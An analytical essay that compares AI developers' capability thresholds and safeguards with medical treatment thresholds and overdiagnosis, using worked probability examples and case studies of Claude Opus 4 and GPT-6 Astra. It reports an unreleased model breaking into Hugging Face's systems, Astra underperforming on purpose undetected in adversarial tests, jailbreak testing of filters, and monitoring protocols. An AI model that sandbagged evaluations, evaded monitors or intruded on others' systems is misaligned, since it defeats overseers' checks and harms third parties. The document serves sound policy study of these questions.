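# Threshold creep and overdiagnosis in dangerous capability evaluations: what medical evidence shows about AI risk thresholds

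## How a capability test leads to a safety decision

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. The developers of the most advanced models run these tests on their own systems, usually before release. They compare the results with their frontier safety policy, a published document that states which capabilities require which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use a model, monitoring, and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run without any filter).

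Doctors have made similar decisions for much longer. They measure something, compare the result with a cut-off, and decide whether to treat the patient. Two problems they have encountered may also arise in AI. Threshold creep happens when a cut-off moves, in either direction, without matching evidence that the change does more good than harm. Overdiagnosis is the correct diagnosis of a condition that would never have caused harm, so treating it brings no benefit. Similarly, an AI developer might raise a threshold as its models approach it, or might restrict a model whose dangerous capability is real but would never have led to a catastrophe.

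METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and nine used capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Legislators have since built on these policies, though each company still words its own thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers.

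### One model, from threat model to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, illustrates each step from capability test to safety decision. The first step is a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the route to severe harm is plausible and measurable, the harm would be new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and its effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, the fear is that a model could automate attacks on a scale that defenders cannot match, or break through OpenAI's own controls.

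Staff derive thresholds from the threat model. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them ("zero-day exploits") without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

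OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every model within the policy's scope. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the real threshold. If the scores leave doubt, OpenAI can order further tests called "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. Testers try to bring out everything a determined attacker could by using a version of the model that rarely refuses and giving it the best available supporting software. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound because attackers may later find better methods.

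Astra's first alarming results came in early August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level, though it had not concluded that Astra was Critical. These two findings differ in their evidence standard, which is how sure a developer must be that a model is above or below a threshold before it acts. OpenAI acted on the weaker finding by pausing internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules and putting automated monitors on every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

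In further tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model writes attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In sessions led by experts, it built one chain of attacks that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first of its models to meet the Critical threshold.

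These strong results come close to the wording of the threshold but do not quite settle whether it was met. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples concern browsers and one operating system, so someone had to judge that the results would extend to other critical systems. At OpenAI, that task falls to the Safety Advisory Group, company leaders who review the test results and make a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and makes the final decision. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

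Under the framework, a Critical finding requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In practice, the halt was only partial. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run. The framework sets detailed standards only for the High level, and in it OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

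OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. At first, only a small group of testers received the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI warned that these safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including cyber defense.

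### The levels in the three policies

The latest known versions as of December 2026 are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026, and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, but no published successor is known. In May 2026, OpenAI issued a separate document to meet new legal requirements, in which it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

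In the table, "ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for a package of protections that includes filters on dangerous requests, access controls, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security for model weights. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's security levels follow a scale from the research institute RAND, on which a higher number means protection against theft by more capable attackers.

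| Developer | Level | What a model at this level can do | What the level triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons with catastrophic potential | ASL-3 protections or better |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on detection and response |
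| Anthropic | Automated AI research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or plausibly account for a doubling in the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security projects; logs of all critical development work; alignment assessments; risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI | High | Significantly increase an existing route to severe harm | Security controls during development; for biology and cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse before release |
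| OpenAI | Critical | Open a new route to severe harm, with no ready precedent | Safeguards during development as well; a halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked Capability Level | Create a material risk of significant but less than severe harm from weapons, or show enough stealth and awareness of its situation that staff cannot rule out a loss of human control | An assessment of remaining risk; mitigations in proportion |
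| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | Create a heightened risk of severe harm through weapons, cyberattack, manipulation or accelerated AI research | The same assessment plus a safety case before external release; recommended security from level 2+ to level 4 |

Anthropic has one further threshold, for AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly sabotage important work. For these systems, it mainly commits to reporting on the risk. In its policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to meet the industry recommendations on its own.

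Companies don't all set thresholds for the same risks. Google DeepMind has a Critical Capability Level for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's table has no row for them. Several thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with an AI model than with the other tools available to them, and companies differ in which other tools they assume. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind assumes no generative AI at all. The same model could therefore be above the threshold at one company and below it at another.

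Google DeepMind also sets an "alert threshold", which a model is meant to reach before a Critical level, with enough margin to last until the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff examine how close it is to the Critical level. If they find the danger still distant and the risk acceptable, they may reset the alert threshold. That is sensible if the first setting was too cautious, but it also means that a positive result can lead to a new cut-off and no new safeguard. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents the Tracked levels, added in an April 2026 update, as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner.

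All three companies rely on their own people to interpret the evidence. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the board and a separate trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead rests largely on what competitors are doing. Besides the problem of independence, the judgments can be subjective. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that its models had crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The written standards are also loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies and gave each less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate, because words such as "severe" and "acceptable" came with no measurable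 conditions. It scored earlier versions of the policies, but Google DeepMind's current text still uses both words.

### A blood-pressure reading and its counterparts

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from aviation, nuclear power and finance, the usual models for managing AI risk. None of the three policies explicitly compares capability testing to medical diagnosis. OpenAI comes closest when it says it aims for tests with "high precision and high recall", terms that have exact equivalents in medicine. The comparison is therefore an analogy, and each part of it needs checking.

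A nurse measures a patient's blood pressure with a cuff. The cuff reading is the test. The clinic uses a cut-off, say 140 millimetres of mercury for the upper number. If repeated readings are above it, the doctor diagnoses high blood pressure and may prescribe treatment, usually a drug. Some patients have high readings only in the clinic because they are nervous, and others have high blood pressure but happen to have a low reading that day. To find out how often cuff readings are misleading, researchers need a reference standard, the best available way of establishing whether a condition is present. For blood pressure, this can be a device that the patient wears for 24 hours.

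With a reference standard in hand, researchers can calculate two properties of the test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test correctly picks out. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. A person with the condition whom the test misses is a false negative, and a healthy person whom it picks out is a false positive. A doctor who wants to know what a positive result means also needs the base rate, which is how common the condition is before anyone runs a test. The proportion of positive results that are correct is

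(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

Suppose, with invented figures, that the cuff has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 people of whom 300 have high blood pressure, it correctly identifies 240 of the 300 and wrongly flags 70 of the other 700, so about 77% of its positive results are correct. If only 30 of the 1,000 have the condition, the same cuff identifies 24 of them and wrongly flags 97 others, so only about 20% of its positive results are correct. OpenAI uses "recall" for sensitivity and "precision" for the proportion of positive results that are correct, so precision depends on the base rate as well as the quality of the test. OpenAI's framework sets no numerical target for either.

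The first half of this vocabulary applies fairly easily to AI. The dangerous capability evaluation is the test, the capability threshold is the cut-off, the company's determination is the diagnosis, and the safeguards are the treatment. One difference is that a blood-pressure cut-off is in the same units as the reading, whereas a capability threshold is written in ordinary language, so somebody has to choose the test score that represents it. Another is that a blood-pressure drug lowers the pressure itself, while most safeguards leave the capability unchanged and are meant to prevent it from causing harm.

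Capability tests mostly lack a reference standard. Cybersecurity comes closest, because a working attack on a real browser directly proves part of what the threshold describes. Nobody can check a biological threshold the same way, because that would mean letting a novice build and release a weapon. Negative results are even harder to verify in either field, since a model may fail a test because the testers didn't know how to bring out its full ability, or because it underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes adversarial tests in which Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected.

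Without a reference standard, researchers cannot calculate sensitivity or specificity for a capability threshold as a whole. Even with one, the estimates would be unreliable because the sample is so small. Researchers can test a blood-pressure cuff on thousands of people, but only a handful of frontier models exist at any time, and OpenAI has so far announced only one finding of Critical capability in cybersecurity, for Astra.

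In AI, the base rate could mean two things, and neither has a settled figure. It could be the share of models that are above a threshold before testing, but each generation is more capable than the last, so past models are a poor guide to the next one. It could also be how often people try to use a model for mass harm. Google DeepMind lets its staff consider the record of past misuse when deciding how strong safeguards must be. That record may be empty for the gravest harms. OpenAI notes that some of the risks it guards against have never materialised.

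## Weighing false positives against false negatives

When deciding whether to add safeguards, a developer has to consider both the test result and which mistake would be worse. A false positive leads the developer to spend money and get in the way of legitimate users for no benefit, while a false negative leads it to release a dangerous model without the safeguards the model needs. Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis, and in 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a formula for it.

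### The treatment threshold

Suppose that a doctor puts the probability that a patient has a disease at p and has no more tests to run. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who is ill: how much better off that person is with the treatment, side effects included, than without it. Let C be the cost of treating someone who is healthy, who gets the side effects and nothing else. Both have to be in the same units, such as months of healthy life. Across many patients like this one, treatment brings an average gain of p × B and an average loss of (1 − p) × C. It does more good than harm when

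p × B > (1 − p) × C,

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + B).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the equivalent formula 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where H, for harm, replaces C. The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. If B is nine times C, the doctor should treat anyone with more than a 10% chance of being ill, even though nine out of ten patients at that threshold are healthy.

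For AI, let p be the probability that a model is above a capability threshold. B is the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if the model is above the threshold, minus the cost of the safeguards, and C is the cost of safeguarding a model that is below it. In a hypothetical example, a model has a 5% chance of being above the threshold before testing, and the evaluation has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Of 1,000 such models, 50 are above the threshold, and the evaluation flags 45 of them and misses 5. It wrongly flags 190 of the other 950 and clears 760. The chance that a model is above the threshold is therefore about 19% after a positive result (45 in 235) and about 0.65% after a negative one (5 in 765).

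| | Chance that the model is above the threshold | If B is 99 times C (act above 1%) | If B is 999 times C (act above 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 5% | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| After a positive result | 19% | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| After a negative result | 0.65% | No safeguards | Safeguards |

When B is 99 times C, the developer should add safeguards after a positive result, even though about four in five positive results are wrong, but not after a negative one. When B is 999 times C, the developer should add safeguards whatever the result. With these error rates, the result affects the decision only if B is between about 4 and 152 times C. A better test would widen that range. The sensitivity would have to rise from 90% to about 98.5% for a negative result to justify not adding safeguards when B is 999 times C.

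In a second paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two further cut-offs for deciding when to test. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only if it is between the two. In the AI example, if the test itself costs nothing and B is 99 times C, the test is worth running when the initial probability is between about 0.2% and 7.5%. If B is 999 times C, that range shrinks to between about 0.02% and 0.8%, so a developer that starts at 5% should go straight to safeguards, though it might still test the model to learn which ones to use.

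Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula for a treatment threshold is easy to misuse. It keeps the probability of disease separate from the harm the disease does, but doctors mix the two up if they define the disease as the event that treatment is meant to prevent. Their example is a blood-thinning drug for people who have already had a blood clot, for which they put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%. In a trial, 7.1% of patients on a placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% of those on the drug. Counting the risk of another clot twice gives a treatment threshold of 83%, which no doctor follows. The correct calculation favours the drug for anyone whose risk of another clot is above 5.9%.

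The corresponding mistake in AI would be to count the rarity of attacks twice. B already accounts for the chance that somebody will use a capability to cause a catastrophe, so p should include only the chance that the model has the capability. A developer that also lowered its estimate of p because terrorists rarely attempt biological attacks would make safeguards look less worthwhile than they are.

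The blood-clot example also shows that even a good trial can't set a threshold without a judgement about how bad each outcome is. The 5.9% threshold assumes that a serious bleed is as bad as a clot. Some patients would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, and for them the same trial data give a threshold of 0.3%.

### Missed crossings and late ones

The worked example used one fixed sensitivity. But dangerous capabilities grow from model to model, and a test is more likely to catch a model far above a threshold than one that has just crossed it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) describe this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*.

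They place danger on a single scale and assume that testers can rank their tests by the level of danger each can detect. The testers' estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test has demonstrated, so it is a lower bound. How densely the tests cover each part of the scale determines a detection rate, r. If the threshold is at y* and the model's true level is y, the chance that testers miss the crossing is

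exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

If the detection rate is a constant k, the chance of a miss is exp(−k × (y − y*)). It is 100% for a model exactly at the threshold y* and shrinks as the model moves beyond it.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. Danger rises by one unit per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. They compare two testing programmes, one with four times the detection rate of the other. The stronger programme detects the crossing after half a step on average. The weaker one misses it just under 10% of the time and otherwise takes about one and a half steps. They then suppose that testers have few tests for dangers above level 6, perhaps because they ran out of money to design them. The chance of missing the crossing is then about 10% for the stronger programme and 40% for the weaker one. If the threshold lies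 where tests are scarce, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

At a detection rate of 0.5, which reproduces the weaker programme's results, the tests catch only 39% of models one unit above the threshold and 63% of those two units above. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being one unit above the threshold and is otherwise below it. A negative result reduces that chance only to about 3%, so a developer with a treatment threshold of 1% would still have to add safeguards.

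For simplicity, the model assumes there are no false positives, so more tests and lower thresholds always look better in it. In practice, a developer that lowers its cut-off to catch crossings sooner will also restrict more harmless AI models. The paper mentions false positives as something to add later.

The paper also lists ways detection can fail that have little to do with test quality. Competition can draw money away from testing. Staff may dismiss early warnings as false positives and then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal, which the paper describes as common "against a tight deadline". Safeguards then come late even though the tests worked.

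### "Cannot rule out": the case of Claude Opus 4

The treatment threshold helps explain why developers sometimes add safeguards without concluding that a model is dangerous. If B is much larger than C, the developer should act well before it is sure the model is dangerous. A "cannot rule out" standard applies this reasoning by requiring the developer to act unless it has good evidence that the model is below the threshold.

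Anthropic decided in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections. The threshold for these protections was an earlier version of today's threshold for non-novel weapons and covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. The policy at the time required the protections if a model reached the threshold or if staff had not yet determined that it was far enough below it.

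Anthropic had begun preparing with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It had judged that model safe to release under its baseline protections, ASL-2, but noticed that the model was improving on tasks related to biological weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's decision to apply ASL-3 protections to its next top model whether or not the tests showed a need. Anthropic wanted the safeguards ready before they were required, and expected to need practice in running them.

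Anthropic then tested Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, mostly with "rule-out" evaluations. If a model does badly enough on one of these, staff can be confident that it is below the threshold. "Rule-in" evaluations are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, and are harder to run because they usually involve human volunteers. For each model, staff collected the best score that any version had achieved during training. One team wrote a report on the results, and another team criticised it before the company's leaders decided.

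Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models reports the most direct test, a trial with volunteers. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic measured uplift by dividing each model group's average by the control group's, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

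Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would be an acceptable risk and that 5 or more would be a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, and every participant made at least one critical error, but Anthropic considered the result too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3. That seems reasonable for such small groups, since each average had a margin of 11 to 13 points either way. If the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.86.

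Other results were mixed. On two long tasks about acquiring and designing viruses, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the capability and a score above 80% as showing it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Biosecurity experts who questioned the model for three days found substantially more risk in some steps towards a weapon, but they also saw errors that would have stopped many real attackers. On a set of virology questions with images, every model beat the average human expert, including Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already judged to be below the threshold, so this test couldn't separate dangerous models from the rest.

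Sonnet 4 had mixed results too. It scored 55% and 64% on the two virus tasks, in the range that Anthropic said called for further evaluation, but Anthropic concluded that it was below the threshold and released it under ASL-2. So Anthropic was applying some minimum probability to "cannot rule out", rather than treating any remaining doubt as enough, but it never stated a number.

Anthropic described the protections for Opus 4 as precautionary and provisional, and said it might remove them if further study showed that the model was below the threshold. Nine months later, in its February *Risk Report* (2026), the company still reported "significant uncertainty about the level of risk actually posed by Opus 4". By then, it automatically required ASL-3 for any model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4. It had not repeated the volunteer trial on its most capable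 model, Claude Opus 4.6, because it reserved such expensive trials for less capable models that might qualify for ASL-2.

This follows the reasoning in Pauker and Kassirer's second paper. If Anthropic would protect its most capable models after either result, a trial on them cannot change the decision, and the money is better spent on models for which it could. But without further trials, the company is unlikely to discover it if the original precaution was unnecessary.

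Anthropic tried to settle the question for biology in general by supporting a large laboratory study. The results were ambiguous, and Anthropic noted that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Cybersecurity questions can be settled faster. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion about GPT-6 Astra in 25 days because its testers could watch the model break into real software.

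### When the imagined harm is very large

As B grows, the treatment threshold in the formula falls towards zero, so a large enough harm seems to justify precautions against any model, however unlikely the danger and whatever the tests show. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising him a huge reward. The man doesn't believe the promise, but the reward is so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the money. A critic could argue that the case for AI safeguards relies on the same reasoning, with an imagined pandemic in place of the reward.

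One reply is that B is the damage from the disaster, multiplied by the chance that the model would cause it and by the share of that risk that safeguards remove, minus the cost of the safeguards. Suppose that a pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage, that each year an unprotected model above the threshold has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to one that would not otherwise have happened, and that safeguards would halve this chance. The safeguards then prevent $50 million of expected damage a year. If they cost $5 million a year, B is $45 million and the treatment threshold is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%, which is an ordinary value even though the possible damage is in the trillions.

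If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.1%. Nobody has the data to choose between these two figures. The reply shows that a vast harm does not automatically justify every precaution, but the dispute is then about a probability that people can set more or less as they like.

Another reply is that precautions can also lead to disaster. Software companies and public agencies could use a model like Astra to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would prevent some of this work. If a catastrophic cyberattack is possible with or without the safeguards, its size doesn't favor either choice, and the decision depends on which makes an attack more likely. This reply is weaker in biology. Blocking one question might slightly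 delay research that helps prevent a pandemic, whereas a biological weapon could kill millions of people.

Developers can also weigh each extra safeguard separately, accepting moderate measures and rejecting extreme ones. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) takes this approach. The company's policy required it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic decided that this did not mean guarding against every possible route to harm or stopping every attempt, partly because such measures would have "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits". The principle is sound, but Anthropic did not publish a calculation of either the costs or the benefits.

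The objection is weaker against the decision about Opus 4 than against the general formula. If there was a 10% chance that Opus 4 was above the threshold, B needed to be only nine times C to justify the safeguards. A 10% chance does not seem far-fetched, because the test scores fell on both sides of Anthropic's own cut-offs. The objection is more serious when a developer relies on a tiny probability, or gives no probability and says only that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability. No test can reduce the probability of such a capability to zero, so a "cannot rule out" standard without a number can justify safeguards on almost any model.

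### What developers know about the benefit

B depends on how much damage an attack would do, how likely the model is to cause one, and how much of that risk the safeguards remove. The potential damage is the best documented of the three. Anthropic's Risk Report focuses mostly on biological weapons that could start a pandemic, and uses past pandemics as a guide. It cites estimates of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from COVID-19 and almost $14 trillion in lost output by 2024. Some sources estimate that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 2% of the world's population.

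The likelihood is much less certain. Terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons, but rarely and with limited casualties. Anthropic wrote that preliminary analysis suggests AI could materially increase the likelihood of such attacks, and cited Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report on converting capability test results into estimates of risk. Anthropic says its own results are hard to convert into a probability because it doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on laboratory experience matters, and it can test only tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. It would also have to estimate how much of the damage to attribute to the AI model, since some attackers would have managed without it.

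In its safeguards report of May 2025, Anthropic called the possibility of AI helping individuals to build such weapons "uncertain and not yet empirically established". It added that nobody could confidently quantify the risk or the expected damage. Without a reliable estimate of B, there are no real figures to replace the ratios of 99 and 999 in the worked example. Anthropic acted because it judged B to be large compared with C, and readers have to take that judgement largely on trust.

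There is more evidence on how well the safeguards work. The main safeguard is a set of filters, themselves language models, that read requests and answers and block those related to biological weapons. An attacker would need a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past the filters) that works on dozens of questions over weeks or months. Anthropic invited the public to attack an earlier version of the filters, which guarded information about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four got past them on all eight, taking an estimated 50 hours on average.

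Anthropic released a different version from the one the public had attacked, and did not expect it to be perfect. The company predicted that a powerful, publicly known jailbreak would be available on at most 10–20% of days. An attacker who had to wait for those days would lose a lot of time, though a patient one might still get some help. This prediction fits Anthropic's claim that the safeguards greatly reduce the risk better than it would fit a claim that they eliminate it.

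The break-in at Hugging Face offers some evidence that safeguards can stop a real cyberattack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that protect its public products as part of its testing procedure. It later tested those safeguards against the incident and believes they would have prevented it. The harm was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the incident doesn't show how often safeguards would stop a catastrophic attack.

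### What safeguards cost

The burdens of safeguards should be easier to measure, because they arise every day. They include computing power, engineers' time, delayed products and legitimate users turned away. So far, "false positive" has meant a wrong finding about a whole model, but a filter can also wrongly block a single request, such as one from a vaccine researcher. Filters make such mistakes even on dangerous models, where the protection may justify them. On a model below the threshold, blocking the researcher has no offsetting benefit and counts towards C.

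Most blocked requests may well be legitimate, for the same reason most positive test results are wrong when a disease is rare. Suppose one request in a million comes from someone trying to build a weapon, and a filter catches almost all of these while wrongly blocking one in a thousand of the rest. It would block about 1,000 legitimate requests for every malicious one. Whether that is acceptable again depends on B and C, this time for a single request.

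Anthropic calls false positives "inevitable", but said in May 2025 that it had reduced them significantly between the research version of the filters and the released one. It expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. Even if that is true, they may still be a problem for biologists, who send much of the traffic in that range.

One experiment shows the trade-off. Anthropic retrained a filter on variations of known jailbreaks, then tested it on later attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of harmless advanced biology questions that the filter blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. These questions are far more specialised than ordinary use, so the blocking rates are a poor guide to what the average customer would experience. Anthropic thought that it could undo much of the increase in blocked questions by training the filter on more examples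 of harmless advanced biology.

In the same report, the filters blocked the question or the answer for 72.3% of a set of difficult virology problems. Anthropic reports this as evidence that the filters cover dangerous biology. But it could also count as a cost to virologists, because the set excludes some clearly hazardous information, and many of the remaining problems are of the kind that a working virologist might need to solve.

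To limit the harm from false positives, Anthropic lets some customers use its models without the filters. It checks that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage rules, and it offers exemptions to organisations it already has a relationship with. A large drug company can probably meet these conditions more easily than a small laboratory or a lone researcher. The exemptions therefore reduce the total harm, but a larger share of what remains may fall on the people least able to argue their case.

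Anthropic also relaxed some of its protections. For the released filters, it used smaller models and aimed for a lower false-positive rate than in the version the public had attacked. It warned that this might make the released system less robust. Anthropic also used offline monitoring, which checked conversations afterwards with slower, more accurate filters. In May 2025, it said this would help measure how often the live filters were wrong. By February 2026, it had made offline monitoring a lower priority because it had not proved useful enough. That may have been a sensible use of staff, but it weakened one of the company's ways of measuring C.

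Anthropic expected the filters to require a moderate amount of extra computing, and concluded in 2026 that it had introduced ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Neither assessment includes the safeguards' burden on anyone else.

OpenAI's more specific figures for Astra indicate how much computing power a false positive would use. OpenAI found that Astra really was above the Critical threshold, but it would have treated a wrongly flagged model in much the same way. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored, although this varies a great deal between tasks. Simple detectors check every word fragment the model produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. When OpenAI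 released Astra in September, it extended monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates other software, "with significant compute cost".

Besides pausing some training for two weeks, OpenAI stopped many other research tasks until it could move them to more secure systems, and a significant number were still waiting on 18 August. Its largest planned training run was on hold until the end of August. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't give a sum. The finding about Astra accounts for only part of this, because OpenAI had begun some of the work in response to the break-in at Hugging Face and might have needed better security anyway.

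OpenAI's rule for serious alerts during development resembles a "cannot rule out" standard on a small scale. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page three teams. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The treatment threshold supports this rule. Pausing one experiment for a few hours does little harm and missing a real breach could do a great deal, so it is right to pause even if most alerts are false.

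An unnecessary pause may be more disruptive for customers. Axios reported that the safeguards could interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, especially long ones that the model carries out by itself. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. OpenAI expected "more friction than we ultimately intend" for defenders at launch. It planned to extend the most advanced cyber functions beyond the first testers through an access programme called Daybreak Blue, and promised to keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Its announcement contains no measured false-positive rate for the cyber filters, so outsiders have no baseline for checking whether the adjustments work.

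Moving a cut-off trades one kind of error for the other, but a better filter or a better-trained model can reduce both. According to OpenAI, Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Such an improvement lowers C without lowering B, so it is reasonable to apply safeguards at a lower probability of danger.

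## Overdiagnosis: correct findings that would never have led to harm

A more accurate test produces fewer false positives, but it cannot prevent overdiagnosis, because an overdiagnosed patient has a real disease that would never have caused harm. Greater sensitivity can make the problem worse, since it lets doctors find smaller and slower-growing abnormalities. If the same thing happens in AI, a developer could measure a model's capabilities perfectly and still restrict it for no benefit.

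### What counts as overdiagnosis

*Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* (Moynihan, Henry and Moons, 2014) defines overdiagnosis narrowly as the detection of an abnormality that would not cause symptoms or shorten the person's life if left untreated. Its broader definition also includes diagnosing people who have mild symptoms or a very low risk of future illness, often under a widened disease definition, when the label and treatment may do them more harm than good. The narrow definition is easier to study because it depends on what would have happened to the patient, whereas the broader one also depends on how the patient values the benefits and harms.

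Cancer researchers make the narrow definition exact by using lead time, which is the time between the day screening finds a cancer and the day symptoms would have revealed it. In *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes*, a case counts as overdiagnosis if

lead time > time from the screening diagnosis to death.

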